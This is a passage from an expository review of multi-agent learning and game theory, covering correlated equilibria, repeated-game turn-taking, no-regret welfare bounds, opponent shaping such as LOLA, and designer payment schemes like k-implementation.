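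Suppose the outsider draws one of four cards at random. Two cards have both drivers swerve, one has only A swerve, and one has only B swerve. Each driver hears only its own instruction. If A hears "drive on", it knows that B will swerve, so driving on gives A 3.5 instead of 3. If A hears "swerve", the outsider could have drawn any of three equally likely cards, and B also swerves on two of them. Swerving then gives A an average of (3 + 3 + 2) / 3, or 2.67, and driving on gives (3.5 + 3.5 + 1) / 3, which is also 2.67, so A cannot gain by disobeying, and the same is true of B.

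Expected welfare is half of 6 plus half of 5.5, which is 5.75. This is halfway between the welfare of the best Nash equilibrium and the optimum, and each driver's expected payoff is 2.875.

No correlated equilibrium does better. Let a be the probability that both swerve, b the probability that only A does, and c the probability that only B does. When A is told to swerve, disobeying gains 0.5 if B swerves and loses 1 if B drives on, so A obeys only if 0.5a ≤ b. Likewise, B obeys only if 0.5a ≤ c. Adding the two conditions gives a ≤ b + c, so both drivers can swerve in at most half of the draws. The remaining draws are worth at most 5.5 each.

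The outsider must keep the card secret. A driver told to swerve obeys because driving on would carry a one-in-three chance of a crash. If the outsider announced the card to both drivers, each would know when the other was about to swerve, and on the two cards that tell both to swerve, each would drive on.

The gain can be larger in other versions of the game. In an example that Ashlagi and colleagues adapt from Aumann, the payoffs are 4 for R, 1 for S, 5 for T and 0 for P. The best Nash equilibrium totals 6 and the best correlated equilibrium totals 6.67, still below the optimum of 8. They prove that a signal can raise the best equilibrium total by at most a third in games with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs, but that there is no limit with a third player or a third action.

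In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a signal cannot raise welfare because defection is dominant, which makes mutual defection the only correlated equilibrium. Ashlagi and colleagues divide the optimal welfare by the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium to measure what a designer loses when it can recommend actions but not enforce them. This ratio is 1.04 in Chicken and 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

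Correlated play can also arise without an outsider. Crippa, Gur and Light (2025) explain in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* that many learning algorithms approach a somewhat looser form of correlated equilibrium when they repeatedly play the same game.

### Taking turns in repeated play

If the same agents meet many times, they can also coordinate by taking turns. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs this would be a mistake, because each player would average 2 per round instead of 3.

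If the temptation T rises to 7 and S stays at 0, the players get 6 in total when both cooperate but 7 when only one does, so the game fails the condition 2R > T + S. Over many rounds, players who take turns defecting each average about 3.5 per round, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

Whether self-interested players would stick to such a plan depends on how likely the game is to continue. Suppose that it continues after each round with probability δ, and that if anyone breaks the plan, both players defect from then on. Under constant cooperation, a player who defects gains 4 at once (7 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), so constant cooperation holds only if δ is at least two thirds.

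Under turn-taking, the only player with a reason to break the plan is the one whose turn it is to cooperate. That player can get 1 now instead of 0, and 1 in every later round, or it can wait for its next 7. Waiting is at least as good if

7δ / (1 − δ²) ≥ 1 / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/6. So in this game turn-taking not only pays more but also holds together when the players are much less likely to meet again.

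It matters who goes first. If δ is 0.9, the player who exploits first expects 36.8 over the whole game and the other expects 33.2. Constant cooperation would give them 30 each, so both are better off taking turns, and they could toss a coin for the first turn. If δ is below 0.75, however, the player who goes second would prefer constant cooperation.

Tewolde and colleagues draw on established results to show that repeating a game can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the single game, provided the players remember what happened and are likely enough to meet again. Baumann and colleagues' learners have no memory, so they could not take turns. Repetition doesn't remove the bad equilibria. Two players who always defect still have no reason to change, so repetition can lower the price of stability to 1 without reducing the price of anarchy.

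### Why the rate of cooperation is not a measure of welfare

Experiments on social dilemmas often report how frequently the agents cooperate. It is an easy number to understand, but it can be a poor guide to welfare. In Chicken, one driver who swerves and one who drives on have a cooperation rate of only 50 per cent, yet their total of 5.5 is 92 per cent of the optimum. (Like the price of anarchy, this percentage depends on the zero point. If we count only the gain over a crash, it is 87.5 per cent.)

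The same rate can also produce different totals, depending on how the agents reach it. The next table shows three ways to cooperate half the time:

| Game | One always cooperates, the other never | Each tosses its own coin | Both follow the same coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chicken | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The rate of cooperation determines welfare in the Prisoner's Dilemma only because fear and greed are equal in this version. At a given rate of cooperation, welfare in Chicken is higher if the agents make different choices, and welfare in the Stag Hunt is higher if they make the same choice.

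More cooperation can go with lower welfare. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium of Chicken, the drivers swerve 67 per cent of the time, sometimes crash, and have an expected total of 5.33. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, one driver swerves and the other does not, so the rate is only 50 per cent, but the total is 5.5. A researcher who compared only the rates would prefer the mixed equilibrium, despite its lower welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation of 7, agents that take turns defecting get a higher total than agents that always cooperate.

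It may also matter who cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues use a trust game in which the first player can invest and the second can share the returns:

| | Second player shares | Second player keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| First player invests | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| First player doesn't invest | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Investing raises the total payoff from 8 to 20 whatever the second player does, while sharing never changes it. The total is therefore at its maximum if only the first player cooperates and at its minimum if only the second does. The lower of the two players' payoffs rises from 0 to 10 when the second player shares the returns of an investment. A researcher who cares about how the players divide the gains should therefore use a welfare function that takes the division into account, rather than rely on the cooperation rate.

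Another approach is to count how often agents reach the welfare optimum. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models in 1,535 scenarios, each built on one of six two-player, two-action games. This count doesn't require deciding which action is cooperative, a choice that would be arbitrary in Battle of the Sexes. It also doesn't depend on where the zero point of the payoff scale is set.

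But such a count ignores how far an outcome falls short. With the Chicken payoffs used here, one driver swerving alone gives a total of 5.5 and counts as a failure, just like a crash with a total of 2. If T were 4 instead of 3.5, one driver swerving alone would tie with mutual swerving at 6 and count as a success. Cobben and colleagues report that such ties are common in their Chicken scenarios when they use the sum, while the minimum and the product select only mutual swerving. In the other five games, the three functions always agree on the best outcome.

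## Why self-interested learners move away from the welfare optimum

Each step a self-interested learner takes changes the other player's payoff as well as its own. We can calculate both effects for any symmetric game with two players and two actions, and so find where a step that raises the learner's own payoff lowers welfare.

Suppose A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q. If A becomes slightly more likely to cooperate, A's own expected payoff changes at the rate

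−[q × greed + (1 − q) × fear],

which is the pull of defection with its sign reversed. B's expected payoff changes at the rate

q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P).

This second rate is the externality. A's switch from defection to cooperation raises a cooperating B from S to R, and a defecting B from P to T. Welfare changes at the sum of the two rates. With the payoffs used here, the rates are:

| Game | A's payoff | B's payoff | Welfare |
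|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 1 − 1.5q | 2.5 − 1.5q | 3.5 − 3q |
| Stag Hunt | 2q − 1 | 1 + 2q | 4q |

The last column is positive in all three games, except in the Stag Hunt when q is exactly zero, so a learner that followed it would move towards cooperation from almost any starting point. A self-interested learner follows the first column instead. The simple learners described earlier adjust a number θ rather than the probability p itself. This multiplies each step by p(1 − p), which changes their speed but not their direction.

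### Dominance, rivalry and distrust

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dominance causes the conflict. A's own rate is −1 whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both agents learn to defect from any starting point. Suppose both start with a one-half probability of cooperating, where each earns 2 on average, and both lower it to 0.4. Each agent gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.3 from the other's, so each earns 1.8. Their rewards keep falling as they learn, but they continue toward defection because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating at every point.

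In Chicken, swerving more often raises driver A's payoff only while driver B swerves less than two thirds of the time. At two thirds, A gains nothing by swerving more, although welfare would still rise at a rate of 1.5 if it did. If A starts with a 0.5 probability of swerving and B with 0.6, both at first learn to swerve more, but B learns faster because it faces the more aggressive driver. Once B passes two thirds, A learns to drive on, and B ends up swerving every time. Welfare ends at 5.5, of which A gets 3.5 and B gets 2. A small difference at the start can therefore decide which of two otherwise identical agents has to yield.

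In the Stag Hunt, learners move away from the welfare optimum because of distrust. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than half the time, so two hunters who both start below one half end up at mutual defection, even though mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. For two hunters who learn equally fast, the boundary between the two basins is p + q = 1, where p and q are their starting probabilities of hunting stag. Starting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 lead both to hunt stag, while 0.7 and 0.2 lead both to hunt hare. If every starting point is equally likely, the hunters reach each equilibrium half the time and their average total payoff is 4.

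The size of a basin can change while the best and worst equilibria stay the same. Suppose a lone stag hunter gets −1 instead of 0. Fear rises to 2, and hunting stag now pays only if the other hunter does so more than two thirds of the time. Two hunters who each start with a 0.6 probability of hunting stag would have learned to hunt stag under the original payoffs, but now they learn to hunt hare. The price of anarchy and the price of stability don't change, because the best equilibrium still has a total payoff of 6 and the worst a total of 2.

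### What no-regret learning guarantees

Computer scientists have proved more general results about learners with low regret. A player's regret is how much more it could have earned per round by playing one fixed action throughout, if the other players' actions had stayed the same. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. One example is Hedge, which keeps a weight for each action and shifts weight towards those that would have done well in past rounds.

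No-regret learners do badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent would have earned 1 more by defecting in each round in which it cooperated, so its regret for not always defecting equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated. For its regret to shrink to zero, that share must shrink to zero too.

In some other games, low regret does limit the loss of welfare. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, extends bounds on the price of anarchy to players who never reach an equilibrium. His method requires the game to be smooth. Let C(s) be the total cost of an outcome s, and let s* be the outcome with the lowest total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s,

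Σ costᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left side is the sum of the costs each player would have if it alone switched to its part in the best outcome. The condition limits how much the other players' bad choices can raise these costs.

The guarantee follows in two steps. A no-regret learner pays, on average, no more than if it had always played its part in s*. Adding this up over all players, the average total cost is at most the average of the left side, and therefore at most λC(s*) plus μ times the average total cost itself. Rearranging gives

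average total cost ≤ λ / (1 − μ) × C(s*).

For the congestion games described earlier, with delays of ax + b and a and b nonnegative, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3. The bound is then 5/2, the same as for equilibria. In the long run, no-regret drivers on such a network will have a total delay of at most 2.5 times the minimum, even if they never stop changing routes.

Similar bounds exist for auctions. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, list guarantees of about 63 per cent of maximum welfare for first-price auctions of several units and 50 per cent for all-pay auctions, in which losing bidders also pay. Welfare here includes the seller's revenue. They prove the guarantees still hold when the bidders in each round are drawn at random from larger populations with different private valuations.

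Learners can also approach these bounds fairly quickly. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, show that players using Hedge can get within any chosen margin of the bound, and the remaining excess halves when the number of rounds doubles. But the guarantee weakens if the game changes. Crippa and colleagues simulate two sellers whose customers become more sensitive to price halfway through the season. A standard no-regret algorithm finds the equilibrium in the first half but fails to settle at the new one in the second. Crippa and colleagues also prove that algorithms designed to track a changing best action can give better welfare guarantees.

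Smoothness cannot give a single bound on the welfare loss that holds for every Prisoner's Dilemma. In the network example, mutual defection is an equilibrium with three times the minimum delay, so no valid bound can be lower than 3. If mutual cooperation had a delay of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the ratio would be 30. In smooth games with a good bound, a player in a very bad outcome can usually benefit by moving towards the best one, but a player who does this alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes worse off.

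### Where equilibria mislead about welfare

The price of anarchy is calculated from the worst equilibrium, which learners may never reach. Piliouras and colleagues examine the games used to prove that the 5/2 bound cannot be lowered. In the worst equilibria of these games, the agents are indifferent between staying and moving. Piliouras and colleagues prove that these equilibria are unstable under a broad class of smooth learning rules and their basins of attraction have zero size. In one game with three agents, any learning path that starts with all agents mixing their actions leads away from the worst equilibrium.

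A bad equilibrium can also be stable but hard to reach. In one game from Piliouras and colleagues, two agents each choose action X or Y. If they choose the same action, each incurs a cost of 10. If they choose differently, each incurs a cost of 1 when the first agent chooses Y and 9 when it chooses X. Both of these outcomes are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 9. For games of this form, Piliouras and colleagues prove that agents starting from uniformly random probabilities have an expected final cost of at most twice the minimum, so at most one start in eight can lead to the bad equilibrium.

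This gives no reason for optimism about the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents are defecting and one switches to cooperation, its payoff falls by 1, so it has an incentive to switch back. The agents end up at mutual defection from every starting point at which both sometimes defect.

Weighting each equilibrium by the size of its basin of attraction gives a better forecast than taking the worst one. But a ratio based on this weighted average depends on the zero point, just as the price of anarchy does. Piliouras and colleagues prove that shifting the costs can make the ratio as large as we like.

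An agent can have low regret even if it always chooses dominated actions. Suppose two agents each get 1 for choosing the same side, left or right, and 0 for choosing different sides. Each side comes in a plain version and a wasteful one, and the wasteful version reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1. If both agents alternate in step between wasteful left and wasteful right, each earns 0.9 per round. An agent that always played plain left instead would match the other only half the time and earn an average of 0.5. Neither agent has any regret, although each would have earned 0.1 more per round by choosing the plain version of the same side. Piliouras and colleagues prove that low-regret agents can also choose only dominated actions in smooth games, even when regret falls as fast as theory allows. Their proof uses specially selected learning algorithms, so it doesn't show that ordinary learners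 tend to behave this way.

Play may also never settle. Piliouras and colleagues show that in a game with six agents and two actions each, a continuous-time version of Hedge can produce chaotic play, even though each agent's average behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. The chaos requires three of the agents to start as exact copies of the other three, which would almost never happen by chance. But when the researchers broke this symmetry slightly in simulations, play moved to various cycles and still did not settle.

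Self-interested learners can move away from the welfare optimum even when it is the only equilibrium. In one example, a large population of drivers chooses between two identical roads. The delay on each road is xᵖ, where x is the share of drivers using it and p is at least 1. Splitting the traffic equally is both the only equilibrium and the welfare optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. But if drivers react too strongly to the last delay, most of them crowd onto one road, find it slow, and switch together to the other. As their reactions get stronger, the average cost approaches 2ᵖ times the minimum, or twice the minimum for p = 1 and 16 times for p = 4.

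This is consistent with the guarantees for no-regret learners, which require learning steps that are small relative to the largest possible delay. The drivers here take larger steps. A researcher who looked only at average behaviour would see half the traffic on each road and wrongly conclude that welfare was at its maximum. To predict welfare, we need to know the agents' learning rule, step size and starting point as well as the payoff table, and we should calculate welfare in each round before averaging. In the three standard games, learners that take small steps settle at an equilibrium, so the equilibrium totals remain a good guide to welfare once we know which equilibrium the agents' starting point leads to.

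### How memory can make cooperation pay

Unlike in the cases so far, an agent's action in repeated play with memory can affect what the other agent deliberately does later. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies A's last action. With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, A earns most by always cooperating if the probability of another round is above one third. Regret is a misleading standard here because it assumes that B would have acted the same way whatever A did. If A always cooperates, it earns 3 per round but has a regret of 1, while if it always defects, it soon earns only 1 per round but has no regret.

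Memory alone doesn't lead learners to reciprocate. If both agents start by acting at random, neither one's actions depend on the other's past actions. Defecting then raises an agent's payoff by 1 and doesn't lower its later payoffs, so both can learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on surprising results in AI research, recounts that independently trained agents kept defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

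Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can escape mutual defection under certain conditions. Each learner remembers the last round and estimates the long-run payoff of each action after each possible outcome. The learners eventually adopt a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. If one player defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

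For Pavlov to be stable, the weight on the next round's payoff must exceed (T − R) / (R − P), which is one half with the payoffs used here. At a weight of 0.6, permanent mutual defection is worth 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3 / 0.4 = 7.5. If the agents don't explore, they move from defection to cooperation as follows:

1. Both agents always defect at first. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection moves towards 2.5. If they started with a more optimistic estimate for cooperating, defection eventually looks worse, and both try cooperation.
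2. The agents now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards 4.375. If their estimate for continuing to cooperate is higher than that, they eventually stop defecting.
3. Both agents cooperate in every round, and their estimate for doing so rises towards 7.5.

The starting estimates must fall within certain ranges, which in this example are 2.5 to 4.375 for cooperating after mutual defection and 4.375 to 7.5 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. The agents must also learn in small steps and rarely explore. Bertrand and colleagues found no cooperation when the agents chose their lower-rated action 20 per cent of the time.

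The most restrictive condition is self-play, in which both agents share one table of estimates. In the steps above, they therefore switch to cooperation in the same round, and neither ever cooperates against a defector. Agents that two companies train separately would not share a table, so this would not be guaranteed. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners cooperated most of the time, but their proof doesn't cover that case. Without memory, no stable set of estimates makes cooperation look strictly better than defection. If the agents are competing sellers, the cooperation they learn harms buyers.

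### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Another way out of mutual defection is to give an agent a model of how the other one learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), and their method is known by the initials LOLA. An ordinary learner asks how a change in its own behaviour would affect its payoff if the other stayed the same. A LOLA agent assumes that the other is about to take a learning step of its own, and takes into account how its own behaviour will influence that step. In symbols, it maximizes

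V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected payoffs, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters that determine their behaviour, and η is the other agent's assumed learning rate. Since Δθ₂, the change in θ₂ as the second agent learns, depends on θ₁, the first agent has an incentive to steer that learning toward behaviour that benefits the first agent.

We can work out what this adds in a game played once. If the agents adjust their probabilities of cooperation directly, A's influence on B's learning step adds approximately

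η(fear − greed) × [p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P)]

to the rate at which A adjusts. The part in square brackets, the benefit to A of B's cooperation, is positive in all three games. The sign therefore depends on whether fear exceeds greed. In the Stag Hunt it does, so A hunts stag more often in order to draw B towards the stag. In Chicken greed exceeds fear, so A drives on more often to teach B to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two are equal and the term is zero, so a LOLA agent without memory learns to defect like any other.

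Memory changes this, because A can make its cooperation depend on B's, which makes it in B's interest to learn to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents that each pursue only their own payoff learn a form of tit-for-tat, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes.

A LOLA agent must know the other agent's payoffs and learning rule, and must either have access to its internal parameters or estimate them from its actions. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner that treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, because each tries to influence the other's learning without expecting the other to do the same.

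*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides later work into methods that, like LOLA, build the other agent's learning step into the agent's own update, and methods that learn from experience how to influence a learner. Advantage Alignment, a recent successor to LOLA by Duque and colleagues, uses a simpler calculation. According to the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the agent favors actions that benefit the other when its own recent results have been better than expected, and actions that harm the other when they have been worse. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that the agent responds to its own results rather than to the other's actions. However, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excluded Advantage Alignment from a tournament because it failed the paper's reproduction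 checks.

Lee and colleagues trained a learning rule called DUOS, which needs only its own payoff table and what it observes during play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies ended up cooperating in 99.8 per cent of rounds. This is weaker evidence for self-interested cooperation than it seems, because when copies trained together, each was rewarded for the pair's average payoff rather than its own.

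Against a naive learner, the same rule led DUOS to exploit its opponent. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues also replayed each run with DUOS using its final strategy, unchanged, from the first match onwards. The naive learner then cooperated only 14.1 per cent of the time, so its cooperation in the original runs depended on how DUOS had changed its strategy along the way. The payoffs for R, S, T and P were 3, 0, 5 and 1, so the cooperation rates imply a total of about 5 per round, compared with 2 for mutual defection. The naive learner received only about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 it would have received under mutual defection. Shaping therefore greatly improved welfare measured by the sum of payoffs, but made it worse than under mutual defection when measured by the minimum.

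An agent that can exploit naive learners may still cooperate with another agent like itself. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that remember every earlier round of a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a program with randomly chosen rules for reacting to the last round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, although each was rewarded only for its own payoff.

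Weis and colleagues explained this result in three steps. Playing against many different programs taught an agent to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. An adaptable agent is open to extortion, in which the partner makes cooperation the agent's best reply but keeps most of the gain, and a new agent trained against a fixed adaptable one learned to extort it. When two extortionate agents then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

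Cooperation depended on both the variety of partners and the agents' uncertainty about them. Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that knew from the start of each game who they were facing. Labelling every agent on a platform might therefore remove the uncertainty that helped lead these agents to cooperate.

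## Incentives paid by an outside designer

An outside designer may be able to change the agents' payoffs even if it cannot choose how they learn. Economists use the term mechanism design for starting from a desired behaviour and looking for payoffs that lead self-interested players to produce it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats reward design in machine learning as mechanism design with a single agent. The task is harder with several agents, because the best action for each depends on what the others do.

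### Paying each agent what the others earn

The simplest solution, as Baumann and colleagues point out, is to pay each agent the sum of the others' rewards. Every agent then earns the total, so whatever raises an agent's own payoff also raises welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A now gets 6 instead of 4 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 4 instead of 2 by cooperating with a defector, so cooperation is dominant. It is also dominant in Chicken, where the totals are 6, 5.5 and 2 with zero, one and two defectors. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter whose partner hunts hare gets 2 either way, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, although neither hunter would lose anything by switching to stag.

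The scheme is expensive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer pays each player 3, or 6 in total per round, to raise their combined original payoffs by 4. With n agents, the designer pays n − 1 times the total welfare.

A designer can reduce the bill without changing anyone's incentives by charging each agent an amount that depends only on the others' actions. Suppose it charges each agent the total that would have resulted if that agent had defected. What remains is the agent's marginal contribution to welfare, the difference its own cooperation makes:

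| Game | Reward for cooperating with a cooperator | Reward for cooperating with a defector | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators now keep 2 each instead of 3, so the designer makes money. But two drivers who both swerve keep only 0.5 each, less than the 1 they would get from a crash in the original game, so they would refuse to take part if they could. Piliouras and colleagues note that researchers in multi-agent learning also reward agents for their marginal contributions, under the name "Wonderful Life Utility", and usually measure a contribution by comparing the outcome with one in which the agent is absent.

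Theodore Groves's payments have the same structure. Each party receives the sum of the others' reported payoffs, plus or minus an amount it cannot influence, and the designer picks the outcome with the highest reported total. An honest party therefore earns more when that total is higher, so it has no reason to lie. The charge for misreporting described earlier, which left A with 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is one example.

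Without such a charge, two agents can cheat together. If each adds 100 to all its reported payoffs, the designer picks the same outcome as before and pays each of them 100 more. The designer also has to know what every agent's action is worth to the others, in a common unit, and it cannot learn this by watching them play.

### Promises that cost nothing

A designer can often get the same behaviour for much less by promising payments for outcomes that will not occur. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; journal version 2004) studies an outside designer that cannot change the rules, forbid actions or impose fines. It can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the players do, and the players must believe it will pay. The paper assumes that players avoid dominated actions, but not that they will find an equilibrium.

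In one example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow machine. An agent alone on the fast machine gets 6, and one alone on the slow machine gets 4. If they share a machine, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. An outside designer promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast machine is now the dominant strategy for the first agent, and choosing the slow one is dominant for the second. They therefore choose different machines, so the designer pays nothing.

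A promise is a k-implementation of an outcome if it leads the players there and costs at most k when they arrive. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible cost of an outcome z is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)],

where x ranges over player i's actions. This is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from z alone.

In the proof, the designer promises to pay player i only for playing their part in z. To make that part dominant, the payment must cover whatever the player could gain from another action, for every combination of the others' actions. Once all players do their part, the designer owes only the payments promised for z itself, which just have to match the gains from deviating there. All the other promises can be as large as necessary because the designer never has to pay them.

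For mutual cooperation in the three standard games, the promises are:

| Game | Promise for cooperating with a cooperator | Promise for cooperating with a defector | Total paid when both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | slightly over 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first promise offsets greed and the second offsets fear, but the designer pays only for greed. (These are the smallest amounts that work for players who avoid dominated actions. Learners need slightly more, since they have no reason to move when two actions pay the same.)

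Take a promise of 2 to anyone who hunts stag alone:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A hunts hare | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Hunting stag now pays 1 more than hunting hare, whatever the other hunter does. Both hunters therefore hunt stag, and the designer pays nothing because neither hunts stag alone.

By the theorem, an outcome costs nothing to implement exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, so bad equilibria are also free to implement. For example, an outsider could keep both hunters hunting hare for free by promising slightly more than 1 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag.

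In Chicken, the outcomes a designer can implement for free may be better than the optimum. Getting both drivers to swerve costs the designer 1 per round and yields a total payoff of 6, while getting only one to swerve costs nothing and yields 5.5. Monderer and Tennenholtz also show that a designer with a suitable signalling device can implement any correlated equilibrium at no cost. One of these, the four-card scheme described earlier, yields 5.75.

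Finding the cheapest promise is easy for a single outcome but can be hard when any of several outcomes would do. *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) reports that the original proof of this difficulty was wrong and gives new ones. The problem with several acceptable outcomes is NP-complete even for two players, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

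### What changes when the players are learning

The Stag Hunt promise costs the designer nothing only if the hunters respond to it at once. If two learners each start with a 25 per cent chance of hunting stag, exactly one of them hunts stag in 37.5 per cent of early rounds. The designer pays the promised 2 in each of those rounds, so the promise costs an average of 0.75 per round until they learn.

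*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proves that no fixed total budget is enough to steer no-regret learners if play lasts long enough. The total amount a no-regret learner gives up may grow with the number of rounds, as long as the average per round shrinks, so the learner can eventually ignore any fixed sum of payments.

The designer's average payment per round can still shrink to zero. For a matrix game with a pure-strategy equilibrium as the target, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average over T rounds need not exceed a constant times T^(−1/4). With 16 times as many rounds, this limit halves, while the limit on the total payment grows eightfold. The designer pays a small bonus for the target action and compensates players when others deviate. In a version of the Stag Hunt, learners without these payments reached the bad equilibrium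 from most of the illustrated starting points, and the payments steered them away from it.

This result doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, so a designer that can only pay must keep paying at least 2 per round to sustain it. The result also depends on what the designer can see. In games with several moves, Zhang and colleagues show that a designer who sees only the moves actually made, and has a fixed limit on payments per round, cannot always steer the players to the best equilibrium.

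The designer also needs information about the agents' payoffs. Most research on steering assumes that the designer already has it, according to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), which studies how to learn the payoffs by offering payments and observing the response. For instance, if A starts to cooperate with a cooperator when the bonus rises from 0.9 to 1.1, its greed is about 1. Such experiments measure only the payment needed to change A's behaviour, not whether B benefits from the change.

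### A planner that learns what to pay

Baumann and colleagues let the designer learn the payments too. Their planning agent adjusts its rewards and penalties to maximize welfare, which they define as the sum of the original payoffs.

Welfare depends directly only on the players' actions, so the planner's payments affect it only after the players have learned from them. If the planner changes a payment while the players' action probabilities stay the same, welfare does not change. The gradient of welfare with respect to the planner's parameters, θₚ, is therefore zero. A standard learning method fails here because it uses this gradient to decide how to adjust θₚ.

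The planner therefore has to look ahead. It assumes that each player i will take a learning step

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ × ∂(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)/∂θᵢ,

where ηᵢ is the player's learning rate, Vᵢ its expected original payoff and Vᵢᵖ its expected payment. For small steps, welfare V after the update is approximately

V + Σᵢ Δθᵢ × ∂V/∂θᵢ.

Only the payment part of Δθᵢ depends on the planner, so the planner adjusts θₚ in the direction

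Σᵢ ηᵢ × (∂²Vᵢᵖ / ∂θₚ∂θᵢ) × ∂V/∂θᵢ.

The second factor measures how changing the payments alters player i's next step, and the third measures how much that step would raise welfare. LOLA uses the same idea, but with the agent's own payoff in place of total welfare.

Suppose both players start the Prisoner's Dilemma with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating, and the planner can adjust each payment separately. Cooperation raises welfare, so the rule raises both payments for it. It raises the payment for cooperating with a defector three times as fast as the payment for cooperating with a cooperator, because a player meets a defector three times as often. It lowers the payments for defection in the same proportion.

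The rule can become ineffective in the Stag Hunt. A player's cooperation in this game raises welfare at a rate of 4q, where q is the other player's probability of hunting stag. If both players almost always hunt hare, this rate is close to zero, so the planner has almost no gradient to follow.

In the experiments, two players started at 25 per cent cooperation and played 4,000 episodes of each of the three games, with the payoffs used throughout here. The planner, a neural network with one layer, could add or subtract at most 3 per player. A small cost term discouraged large payments of either kind. Baumann and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, and then continued for another 4,000 episodes with the planner switched off:

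| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare without planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Welfare with planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Welfare after switch-off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |
| Mutual cooperation with planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation after switch-off | 0.5% | 54% | 99.6% |

The planner brought welfare close to the maximum of 6 in all three games, although Chicken left little room for improvement. Cooperation reliably continued without the planner only in the Stag Hunt, which is also the only one of the three games where mutual cooperation costs nothing to implement. Both results follow from the fact that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, so neither player gains by deviating, even without a planner. In the other two games, a player can gain by deviating from mutual cooperation, and the designer has to keep counteracting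 that incentive.

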